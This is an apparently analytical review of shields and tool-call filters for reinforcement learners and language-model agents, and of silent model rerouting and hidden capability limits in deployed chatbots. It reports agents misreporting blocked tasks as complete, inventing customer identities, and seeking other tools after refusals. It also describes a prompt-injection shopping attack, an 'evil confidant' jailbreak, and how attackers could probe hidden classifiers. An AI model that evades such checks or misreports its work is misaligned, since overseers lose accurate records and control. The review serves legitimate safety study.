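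The other experiments mainly compared learners with and without a shield:

- A simulated car driving around a block never crashed with a shield and learned faster. Without one, it was still crashing at the end of training.
- In the water tank, learners with and without a shield all found the best policy, but those with a shield found it much sooner.
- In the Atari submarine game Seaquest, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing how well the learner played.

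These results are good evidence for shields in small simulated worlds, but they do not show which placement is better. Random replacement did better than restricting the choice on Krasowski and colleagues' balancing tasks.

Choosing a random or fixed replacement also fails to account for what happens next. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) used safe simulations of the next few steps to update the estimated value of the available actions. In grid worlds, even a short look ahead could be enough to find the best path.

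### Shields with a wrong or incomplete model

To play the game in advance, the program needs a model of what the environment can do. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, if the environment ever does something the model excludes, the program counts the game as won and the shield may then do anything. This is because a shield that had to handle every conceivable event might not exist. But it means the guarantee can end when the operators need it, such as when the water tank springs a leak and drains faster than the model allows.

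Sometimes engineers know what can happen but not how likely it is. Suppose a robot has tried an action 20 times without crashing. A shield that relies only on the observed crash rate sets the probability of a crash to zero, although the usual 95% confidence interval extends to about 17%. After 2,000 attempts without a crash, the interval extends to only about 0.2%. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) built shields that estimate such an interval for every relevant transition and assume the worst probabilities within it.

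Their shield also limits the total risk of crashing over a whole run, because a 1% risk at every step would become a 63% risk over 100 steps. It starts with a risk budget for the run. At each choice, it assigns a budget to every state that might follow, and the average over those states must not exceed what is left. For example, if 10% remains and an action leads equally often to two states, the shield could assign 20% to the first and 0% to the second, provided the second offers a completely safe way to continue.

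The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman. Shields that treated the estimates as correct often earned high rewards, but with little or moderate data they often missed the required level of safety. The robust shields met it, but they were overcautious when data was scarce, and sometimes there was too little data to build one at all. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, repeated for three training runs, so the experiments could not have detected rare failures and are weaker evidence than the proof.

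The proof gives a weaker guarantee than a shield with a correct model would. It holds only if the intervals contain the true probabilities, which they do with 95% confidence. In that case, the chance of breaking the rule stays within the budget. The engineers must also know which transitions are possible, or at least the smallest probability that any possible transition can have. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that updates its estimates during training, but it too assumes an unchanging environment with a known structure. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) points out that a shielded learner may break the rule if the structure is wrong.

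*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) addresses shields whose assumptions about the environment are wrong. One of its examples is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when methane is present, because it could ignite the gas. The original shield assumes that high water and methane never occur together, so its behaviour is undefined when they do.

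Their system checks at every step whether the environment still fits the assumptions. If it doesn't, the system pauses the learner and weakens the assumption that failed. If no controller could then obey all the rules, it also weakens the rules as little as possible. It then builds a new shield and produces a readable account of the changes. Georgescu and colleagues report full compliance and nearly the best possible reward in the simulated mine and in Seaquest, though full compliance is a weaker guarantee once the system has weakened a rule.

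When the mine has both high water and methane, one of the rules has to be relaxed, because running the pump risks an explosion and stopping it risks a flood. Looking for the smallest change to the rules cannot show which is worse, so the mine's operators would have to decide that in advance.

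## Language-model agents whose tool calls are blocked or rewritten

A traffic-light shield picks from a handful of outputs, but a language-model agent can request almost anything it can put into words. So nobody can list all the agent's permitted actions in advance, and it is often unclear which of them is nearest to a forbidden one.

A tool call is an agent's request to use a tool. It names the tool and gives its arguments, such as "copy files" with a source folder and a destination. The harness is the software that runs the calls and returns the results to the model. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) identifies three points in this loop where a defence can intervene: before the model reads its prompt, before the harness runs a call, and before the model reads the result. Just before a call runs, the software can refuse it, change its arguments or request another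 from the model. By changing the result, it can alter the model's record of what it has done.

### Three permitted steps that destroy the files

Suppose an agent is freeing up space on a company laptop. It plans to copy 200 reports to outside storage, delete the originals and empty the temporary folder. The company forbids sending files outside, so a filter changes the destination in the first call to the temporary folder, then reports success.

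| Step | Call the agent wrote | Call the harness ran | Result the agent read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy the reports to outside storage | Copy the reports to the temporary folder | 200 files copied |
| 2 | Delete the originals | The same | 200 files deleted |
| 3 | Empty the temporary folder | The same | Folder emptied |

Every executed call was permitted, so an edit automaton that suppressed the forbidden copy and inserted the permitted one would count as sound. But the reports are gone, and the agent will probably tell the user that they are safely in storage.

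Suppose the first result had read: "Outside storage is not permitted. The filter copied the reports to the temporary folder instead." The agent would know that once the originals are deleted, emptying the folder destroys the only remaining copies, and a competent agent would keep the originals or ask the user. It could still ignore the message, so the company might also want a rule that an agent may delete a file only after copying it somewhere permanent. That rule works only if the harness records the call that was executed. If it records the proposed call instead, its history shows a copy in outside storage, and the rule allows the deletion.

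An investigator could also be misled by seeing only the executed calls. They look like sabotage, because the agent seems to have put the only copies in a folder it was about to empty. The proposed calls show a sensible plan, but on their own they don't explain why the files are missing.

Refusing the copy would have been simpler than redirecting it. The agent would then have had no reason to think a copy existed, and the filter would not have put one in a folder that programs routinely empty.

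### Removing forbidden tokens as the model writes

Software can also intervene while the model is still writing the call. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one. Constrained decoding sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and scales up the rest. The rules are often a grammar, such as the required format of a tool call. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes this case as removing every token that would provably lead to an output outside the grammar.

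Replacing a forbidden output with the nearest permitted one can badly distort the model's choice. Suppose an agent is tidying a mailbox and is not allowed to delete everything. Without that restriction, it would write "keep" 40% of the time, "delete all" 59% and "delete drafts" 1%.

| Call | Unconstrained | Forbidden call excluded, rest scaled up | Forbidden tokens removed one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
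| Keep | 40% | 97.6% | 40% |
| Delete drafts | 1% | 2.4% | 60% |
| Delete all | 59% | 0% | 0% |

The software cannot forbid the token "delete", because a permitted call begins with it. Once the model has written "delete", the only permitted continuation is "drafts". If the software always picks the most probable permitted token, the agent will delete the drafts every time, even though the model assigned that call one-fortieth the probability of keeping the mail. Deleting the drafts is arguably closer to deleting everything than keeping everything is.

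*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a purely mathematical example. A model writes five binary digits at random, and a grammar accepts every string that starts with 1 but only 00000 among those that start with 0. The 17 valid strings are equally likely under the model, so each should have a probability of 1/17. Removing forbidden tokens gives 00000 a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/32.

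A formula in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) explains the size of this error. Let α be the share of probability that the model gave to permitted tokens at one step. Constrained decoding multiplies the original probability of each valid output by

1 / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ).

For 00000, α is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at the other four, so its probability is multiplied by 16, from 1/32 to 1/2. For strings that start with 1, every α is 1, so their probabilities don't change. An output therefore gains the most probability when the model had to be forced into it repeatedly.

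The same work proves that each of these steps is a projection, meaning that of all distributions over the permitted tokens, the rescaled one is closest to the model's by a standard measure called KL divergence. The distortions at each step add up to what the work calls a "projection tax". As with the stuck robot, taking the nearest permitted option at every step doesn't give the nearest permitted result overall.

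Park and colleagues analysed this problem in 2024 and proposed a remedy called grammar-aligned decoding, which *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) credits to them. According to *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025), they showed that the software should multiply each token's probability by the chance that the text after it will be valid. In the mailbox example, that chance is 1 in 60 after "delete" and 100% after "keep". The weights become 60% × 1/60 = 1% for "delete" and 40% for "keep", which gives the correct ratio of 1 to 40.

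Nobody can compute this chance exactly for a realistic grammar, because it depends on every possible continuation. Park and colleagues estimated it from earlier samples, which works only if those samples cover the valid outputs well. Later methods pursue the same goal in other ways. *AdapTrack* (2025) defines the goal as keeping the ratio between any two valid outputs' probabilities the same as before the constraint. The software can achieve this exactly by letting the model write freely and discarding outputs until one is valid, but this can take very long if valid outputs are rare.

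Constrained decoding can be useful despite the distortion. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* reports that when the constraint fits the task well, it helps a small model more than a large one. A grammar that describes correct programs supplies knowledge the small model lacks.

Unlike the thermostat described at the start, the model reads its own earlier tokens, including any the filter forced. But forced tokens look the same as those the model generated freely, so after the mailbox call, the model would read that it had deleted the drafts and continue as though it had decided to.

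### Asking, stopping or trying again

Most systems for controlling agents wait until the call is complete. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing rules. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, and a rule requires the user's confirmation unless the recipient is a verified family member.

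AgentSpec offers four responses:

- It can ask the user to inspect the action and confirm it.
- It can have a language model examine the situation and decide what to do.
- It can run an action that the rule's author chose in advance.
- It can stop the agent.

Only the predefined action replaces one action with another, and its fixed replacement need not resemble what the agent proposed. A careless author could use a predefined action to build the file-copying filter described above.

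Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions in simulated household tasks, and that checking the rules took milliseconds. Writing the rules is harder. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the household rules, about 96% of the actions flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that makes the model write a different call when its first one would break a rule. The rules can concern order, such as "confirm the customer's identity before opening an order", or stored data, such as "refund only to the original payment method or a gift card". Agent-C keeps a history of all executed calls and their results. When the model writes a new call, Agent-C provisionally adds it to the history and uses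 a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, to determine whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules. If none could, the model has to try again.

The method depends on how much access Agent-C has to the model. With an open model, Agent-C erases the text back to the start of the faulty call and makes the same mistake less likely on the next try. It can also redo a single argument if the value has the wrong type. With a closed model, Agent-C has to request the whole call again, because the companies that sell access don't reveal all the token probabilities. If the model runs out of tries, Agent-C runs no call and adds an error message with possible reasons to the model's context.

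Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which simulates 115 customer-service tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. In the table, the first number is the percentage of runs that followed every rule. The second is the percentage of runs that followed every rule and completed the task.

| Model and tasks | No enforcement | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7 / 25.5 | 84.1 / 37.4 | 100 / 53.3 |
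| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3 / 17.3 | 79.3 / 38.7 | 100 / 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0 / 76.5 | Not tested | 100 / 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 / 42.0 | Not tested | 100 / 43.5 |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9 / 71.0 | Not tested | 100 / 73.6 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 / 38.0 | Not tested | 100 / 42.8 |

The 100% figures follow from the design, because Agent-C never runs a call that breaks its rules, and the evaluation used the same rules. The guarantee assumes that no other program changes the data in the meantime, and it covers only rules that somebody wrote down.

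Agent-C roughly doubled the open model's compliant completions and slightly raised those of the closed models, which were among the strongest available at the time, even though enforcement could have made the agents less useful. AgentSpec did somewhat better than Agent-C on one set of airline tasks. The comparison is also a little unfair to AgentSpec, since Kamath and colleagues configured it only to reject calls and return an error, leaving out its other responses.

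Unlike an outside rewrite, a retry in Agent-C lets the model choose the replacement itself, using all the information it has about the task. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send a refund to the wrong account, Agent-C stopped the call, and the agent refused the refund and passed the customer to a human. A fixed formula would more likely have changed the account number and sent the money. Retrying also keeps the model's record accurate, because the call it reads afterwards is the one the harness ran. In the file-copying example, a model that had chosen the temporary folder itself would at least have had a correct record of where the files were.

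As with the quadrotor policies, though, an overseer who sees only the executed calls can't distinguish a model that proposes ten forbidden refunds before a permitted one from a model that proposes a permitted one on its first try.

### Telling the agent what went wrong

Summers and colleagues measured how much an explanation helps. Their system records where each piece of information in a tool call came from. In one task, a user asks an agent to buy a shirt again, and the agent reads an advertisement telling it to buy diet pills. The call to buy the pills looks normal, but the system blocks it because the product number came from an email instead of the user's order history.

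They ran the same rules with three different responses, using the model Qwen3 235B. In all three versions, almost none of the attacks succeeded. What changed was the share of the users' own tasks that the agent completed, compared with no defence:

| Response to a violation | Change in completed tasks |
|---|---|
| Stop the agent | −36.2 percentage points |
| Return "You have violated a security policy" and let it continue | −10.5 |
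| Return the broken rule, a specific message and suitable sources of information | +6.5 |

The agent completed about 61% of its tasks when it received the specific message, compared with roughly 55% without any defence. The message helped because it reached the agent just as an attack was diverting it from its task.

Part of the gain may come from hints. The message in the shopping task is "Buy shirt from order history", which repeats the user's request and adds where to look. A language model wrote most of the rules separately for each task, with examples from the same benchmark. A company that has to write one set of rules for thousands of unforeseen requests can't be that specific. On another benchmark, the rules were too strict and lowered the completion rate of the model Kimi K2.5 by forbidding some safe actions. Still, the three versions enforced identical rules, so the experiment is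 good evidence that an agent's success after a block depends heavily on the information the system gives it.

### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result, also on τ-bench, with two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. One version of the agent ran every call immediately. In the other two versions, the same model also served as a planner and as a verifier that could reject a call and explain why. Only one of these verifiers had the company's rules in its instructions.

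With GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks, the verifier stopped 94.1% of the calls that broke the rules, but very few runs completed the task without breaking a rule. In this table, the first number is the percentage of tasks completed, safely or not, and the second is the percentage completed safely.

| Model and tasks | No verifier | Verifier | Verifier given the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 / 0.0 | 25.3 / 0.7 | 23.3 / 0.0 |
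| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2 / 0.0 | 20.0 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 / 0.7 | 26.0 / 5.3 | 25.3 / 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 / 2.6 | 5.5 / 4.4 | 5.5 / 2.9 |

The agents rarely completed tasks safely even without a verifier to block their tool calls. Their safe completion rates were between 0% and 2.6%, and in most settings adding the verifier raised them slightly. Among runs with no tool errors, 18.7% succeeded when the verifier rejected something and 21.3% when it did not. The verifier's main drawback was that agents processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens with it.

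The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) says that agents whose calls were blocked found other unsafe routes. That may have happened in some runs, but it can't explain why the agents were almost as unsafe when nothing blocked them. The survey notes that nobody has independently replicated the figures, and it gives them its lowest certainty rating.

A better explanation is that the verifier did not catch the most common violation. In 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop runs, the agent used made-up information, such as an invented customer identity. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted it. The verifier's instructions told it to approve every customer search, since an agent has to search before it can confirm an identity, so a verifier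 that follows them will let an invented name through. Sah and colleagues suggest using ordinary software to check that every identifier in a call appeared earlier in the session.

After the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, the harness ran the agent's last proposal anyway, to keep the conversation moving. This happened in only 28 runs, and counting them as failures would have changed the results very little. In a real shop, though, an agent could get a forbidden refund through by proposing it three times in a row.

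Other results suggest that the near-zero figures are due more to these models and this verifier than to blocking in general. With Qwen3-8B, a smaller model than either of these, Agent-C completed 42% of the shop tasks compliantly, although its evaluation did not use the same strict audit for invented information. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) put four small checks in front of an airline agent's tools, using ordinary code that read the booking database and returned a reason for every rejection. With gpt-4o-mini, the share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. With the stronger gpt-5.2, it rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody repeated that test.

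Nearly all of the improvement for gpt-4o-mini came from one check, which stopped the agent from cancelling ineligible bookings. All 161 of its rejections were correct, while another check was right only 5% of the time. On shop tasks, where the tools already blocked forbidden changes, the checks added little.

### Do agents stop trying?

An agent whose tool calls are refused might learn to stop proposing forbidden actions. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested this on three American models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, and three Chinese ones, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7. They gave the models tools from six fields, including medicine, finance and law, and mostly asked them for data they should not retrieve. Each request ran under three conditions: no monitoring, silent monitoring, and enforcement, which refused forbidden calls and removed personal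 information from tool results. The study produced 17,420 usable records.

Enforcement clearly reduced leaks, meaning runs in which the model made a forbidden call and then repeated personal information in its answer. Under neutral instructions, leaks fell by 6 percentage points for Claude and by 31 for GLM, with the other models in between. But the share of runs with a forbidden attempt hardly changed, by 4.5 points at most, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of 10 to 13 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

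The study counted attempts in a way that makes even a large effect hard to detect. A run counted as unsafe after one forbidden call, and the model got no sign of enforcement until the system refused that call. A model that stopped after its first refusal would therefore score the same as one that tried ten more times. The result shows, unsurprisingly, that enforcement doesn't prevent the first attempt when the model hasn't been told about it.

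What the models do after a refusal matters more, but Cartagena and Teixeira give only preliminary observations about it. Some models stopped, others tried different tools, and a few reported completing a task that the system had blocked. A user who reads such a report is as badly informed as one whose agent didn't know its tool call had been rewritten.

In one run with enforcement, Claude relied on a filter it had only assumed was there. A prompt tried to make it play an "evil confidant" who ignores security rules. In its reasoning, Claude recognised the manipulation and resolved not to go along with it, but it then requested four passwords and keys on the grounds that the tools had their own access controls. The system did refuse the requests, but without enforcement they would have succeeded. Claude came to depend on the filter through its reasoning, rather than through training as the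 quadrotor policies did.

### What carries over to silent rewriting

Sah and colleagues, and for the most part Cartagena and Teixeira, studied refusals that the agent could see. Some of their findings apply equally to rewriting. A filter that doesn't recognise an invented customer as a violation will neither block nor rewrite the call. A silent rewrite is also unlikely to discourage further attempts, because the agent gets no sign that its call was forbidden. Keeping personal data out of the model's reach should prevent leaks whichever method the filter uses. Part of the reduction that Cartagena and Teixeira measured may come from the way their system edits tool results.

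The figures on recovery don't apply to silent rewriting, since a silently corrected agent has no refusal to recover from. It might well finish more of its plans, but finishing a plan is a poor measure of success when one of its steps did something other than what the agent requested. Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of their unprotected agent's failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error. Those failures came from tools that accepted forbidden calls, but silent rewriting can produce the same mismatch between the agent's beliefs and the data even when the filter works as intended.

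False alarms also do more harm when a check silently changes a call than when it openly blocks it. The check that was right only 5% of the time wrongly blocked about 19 permitted calls for each real violation it caught. An agent that is told why a call was blocked can tell the user or try another way. If the check had silently rewritten those permitted calls instead, the airline would have had wrongly altered bookings, and the agent would have treated them all as correct.

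None of these experiments compared a silent rewrite with a reported one. Summers and colleagues came closest by comparing three versions of a message to the agent. Agents completed more tasks when the message gave more information, but even the least informative version revealed that something had gone wrong. Researchers could easily test the difference directly by applying the same rewrites to the same tasks, telling the agent about them in half the runs, and comparing the final data and what the agent tells the user.

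The question is already practical. Agent software increasingly supports hooks, small programs that run at set moments such as just before a tool call. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets a hook return changed arguments, and LangChain, a framework for building agents, lets a human reviewer edit a call before it runs. Developers use such edits for sensible purposes, such as limiting a search to one folder. What the model learns depends on the text it reads afterwards, and there are three main possibilities:

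- The text shows the original call and an ordinary result. The model has no reason to doubt that its own call ran, as in the file-copying example.
- The text shows the edited call as though the model had written it. The model can see where the files went, but not that somebody overruled it or why, so it may make the original request again.
- The text shows the original call, the edited call and the reason for the change. This takes a few more tokens and gives the model what it needs to revise its plan.

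Telling the agent why its call was changed can reveal a security rule to an attacker who is steering the agent, so a developer may want to leave out the reason. This risk is a much weaker argument for hiding the change itself. When a human reviewer edits a call, the reviewer knows what changed, but the user may have only the agent's summary, which can't mention an edit the agent wasn't told about.

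## Chatbots that changed the model or weakened the answer without notice

Companies that run chatbots also replace outputs they consider risky, but more loosely than the filters described so far. The company may send a request to a more cautious or less capable model, or weaken the answer of the model the user chose. It doesn't look for the permitted answer closest to the original, and often the chosen model never writes an original to compare with. These cases are mainly relevant to disclosure, because a user who isn't told about the change will judge the answer as the chosen model's normal work.

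### ChatGPT's switch for emotional messages

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that sent some ChatGPT messages to a different model from the one the user had selected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reposted by the software developer Willison (2025) that ChatGPT might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The replacement would be GPT-5 or a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The system chose a model for each message separately, so the next reply could come from the original model again.

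According to The Decoder, an update to GPT-4o that spring had made the model more flattering, to the point of affirming destructive emotions, including suicidal ones. OpenAI rolled the update back, but many users had formed strong attachments to the chatbot. Switching models for a single message is a fairly light response to these problems, since it leaves the rest of the conversation alone.

ChatGPT did not notify users of a switch, but Turley said it would name the active model when asked. This helps only users who already suspect a switch, and they would have to ask after every reply. Asking might also have caused a switch, because The Decoder reports that ChatGPT also sent questions about the model's own persona or awareness to a stricter model.

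One user's technical review found that the system often rerouted harmless personal messages too, although OpenAI had first presented the routing as a safeguard for "acute distress". Paying subscribers objected that they had chosen one model and were getting another. Nield noted in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they could not turn the routing off, and quoted one who called the model menu "basically UI theater".

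One reason not to show a notice about flagged words is that someone in distress might take it as a rebuff and stop talking. Turley's statement did not include this argument, and the argument would not justify hiding the model's name. A small label naming the model under every reply would have informed curious users without commenting on anyone's state of mind. The safety notices that OpenAI's help pages described for ChatGPT in mid-2026 concern biology and cybersecurity, not emotional messages.

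### Codex requests that went to an older model

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its programming agent Codex and the first model the company rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), warned that some requests with elevated cyber risk might go to the older GPT-5.2 instead. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explained that the risk is hard to judge because a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from a developer who wants to fix them or from an attacker who wants to use them. While it adjusted its monitors, OpenAI expected them to affect some legitimate security work.

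A week later, a subscriber wrote in *Ask HN* (2026), a Hacker News forum thread, that Codex had become much slower one afternoon and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logging, which an ordinary user would not have known to do, and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. This is one person's account, and the log records which model answered but not why.

The benchmark scores that OpenAI published at launch give an idea of what such a user lost:

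| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (solving real software problems) | 56.8% | 55.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (working from a command line) | 77.3% | 62.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a desktop computer) | 64.7% | 37.9% |
| Cybersecurity challenges | 77.6% | 67.7% |

Someone fixing ordinary bugs might never have noticed the switch, but someone automating desktop work would have lost a lot of capability. The switch reduced hacking ability only moderately, since GPT-5.2 still solved about two thirds of the security challenges. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 also refused more security-related requests, which these scores may not reflect.

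OpenAI had already begun rerouting requests when it promised to notify users. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user quoted the company's plan to add notifications to every version of Codex and complained that false alarms were locking people out of the new model. By late April, Codex showed a notice when it rerouted a request, according to Vaughan.

Vaughan also found dozens of false positives reported on GitHub, where OpenAI hosts Codex's code. The flagged requests involved login systems, network protocols, security tests and, in one case, routine user interface work. An account that was flagged repeatedly could have all its requests sent to GPT-5.2. The reports show that false positives disrupted ordinary work, but not how often, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many requests the monitors checked.

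OpenAI chose blocking for its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses a model. If suspicious activity passed a threshold, OpenAI could suspend access, and further requests would return an error with the code "cyber_policy". An error is more disruptive than a weaker answer, but a program can respond to it by stopping, alerting a person or using another provider. Refusing an agent's tool call differs from rewriting it in much the same way. OpenAI thus planned to give software a clearer signal than human subscribers were getting at the time.

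### The visible and hidden safeguards of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, but more safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. In the launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic described classifiers, separate AI systems that check for misuse in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. If a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user was told every time. Anthropic said this switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

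The post covered only these three safeguards, although its stated aim was to go through each of the new ones. A fourth appeared on page 13 of the system card, the 319-page safety report published with the model (Understanding AI, *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*). Anthropic replaced the passage two days later, but Willison (2026) had already copied it in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

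This safeguard applied to requests about developing the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. The original card stated that it would "not be visible to the user" and that Fable would not fall back to another model. Anthropic would instead make Fable's answers less effective, using methods such as these:

- Prompt modification changes the request before the model reads it.
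- Steering vectors are fixed patterns of numbers, which software adds to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of adjustments to the model and leaves most of it unchanged.

Press reports often confused the hidden safeguard with the visible ones. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* described it as quiet rerouting to a lesser model, and WinBuzzer (2026) called it a measure against distillation. In a visible fallback, the user gets a normal answer from Opus 4.8, labelled as such, whereas the hidden safeguard gave a worse answer than Fable could have given, still under Fable's name.

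The original card estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations could have had a large share of their requests weakened. If 0.1% of organisations accounted for all of the weakened requests and sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic would have weakened 30% of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, it would have weakened 3%.

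Anthropic's reason was that Fable might help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it thought it needed a technical barrier against the developers most willing to break them. In another part of the original passage, which Zvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company said that it expected little effect on anything else and that Claude would "still respond helpfully". That phrase is hard to reconcile with deliberately limiting how much the answer helps.

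### The criticism and the reversal

Objections began within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected several in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for research in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

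Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own research while hindering everyone else's, so the most advanced AI would keep improving and power would become more concentrated. Making the safeguard visible does not address this objection. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argued instead that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from building frontier models with Fable, and that its serious mistake was hiding the intervention.

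Within 48 hours, Anthropic changed the policy so that flagged requests about frontier development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and the API would return a reason for each refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation, in which it apologised and called the hidden version "the wrong tradeoff". Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

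Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in the model. Anthropic says the version it launched did not increase those signs, but the prototypes show that trying to weaken a model in only one respect can have effects its designers did not intend.

### Are hidden safeguards harder to probe?

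Anthropic defended its original choice by saying that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. The company said a hidden safeguard can be narrower, so it could release Fable quickly with very few false positives.

A notice that appears whenever the classifier flags a request would help an attacker evade it. The attacker could reword the request until the notice stopped appearing, and would see after each attempt whether the request had been flagged. Without a notice, the attacker has to judge from the quality of the answers. Suppose Fable normally succeeds at a task 80% of the time, and 60% of the time when weakened. By a standard calculation, the attacker would need about 80 attempts with each of two wordings to have a good chance of telling which one triggers the safeguard.

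An honest researcher would need the same 80 attempts to find out whether the safeguard had weakened an answer. A rival company with a large budget can afford them more easily than a university group, so secrecy may protect least against the competitors Anthropic was most worried about. Rivals also knew about the safeguard, because Anthropic had disclosed it in the card, and could get their most important answers from another model.

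A hidden classifier could plausibly also be narrower than a visible one. When attackers can see exactly where the boundary is, the designer has to flag harmless requests near it to catch small rewordings. Goldman reports that Anthropic warned of more false positives as it refined its safeguards. But few users can report a false positive they cannot see. Codex users could complain about theirs because they had learned of the switch from a log or a notice, and OpenAI used their reports to adjust its classifier. Anthropic could review a sample of flagged requests itself, but it would have to guess what some users were trying to do.

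The comparison depends on how much harm each false positive does as well as how many there are. A researcher whose harmless request visibly falls back to Opus 4.8 loses some quality but can rephrase the question. If the answer is weakened without notice, the researcher may use it to set up a training run that takes days, then blame the method when the run fails. A visible safeguard that makes ten times as many mistakes still does less harm overall if each hidden mistake is more than ten times as harmful.

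Companies can also make probing harder without hiding the result. Anthropic charges for some requests even if it blocks them before Fable writes anything, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The policy covers biology, distillation and frontier development. Someone who tries hundreds of wordings has to pay for each one, but legitimate users also pay when the classifier flags their requests by mistake.

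According to the same page, false positive rates were lowest in those three areas as of September 2026. So about three months after the reversal, the visible safeguard for frontier development was among Anthropic's more precise ones. This weakens the case for secrecy, although Anthropic gives no rates and no comparison with the hidden version. The low rates may also partly reflect a broad definition of a correct block. In biology, Anthropic deliberately redirects a large share of requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and it may not count redirecting a harmless one as a mistake.

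### What an evaluator can do with a visible fallback

Telling evaluators when a model has been switched helps them interpret its scores. On a newer version of Terminal-Bench, the command-line test on which GPT-5.3-Codex had outscored GPT-5.2, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. Anthropic could explain part of the gap between Mythos and Fable because it knew that 20.9% of Fable's attempts had triggered a safeguard and continued with Opus 4.8.

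If the flagged attempts had scored Opus's average and the others Mythos's, Fable would have scored about 86.9%. Its actual score may have been lower because the flagged tasks were harder than average, because changing models partway through a task lowers scores further, or by chance. To investigate these possibilities, an evaluator needs a record of which attempts switched models.

Independent evaluators can also label their results correctly. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis listed its Fable score as "with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8". Under the hidden safeguard, the firm would not have known to add such a label. This would have mattered most in tests of a model's ability to do AI research, since those tasks resemble the ones the safeguard was meant to weaken. An evaluator might have concluded that Fable was worse at such research, and therefore less dangerous,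 than its underlying model really was.

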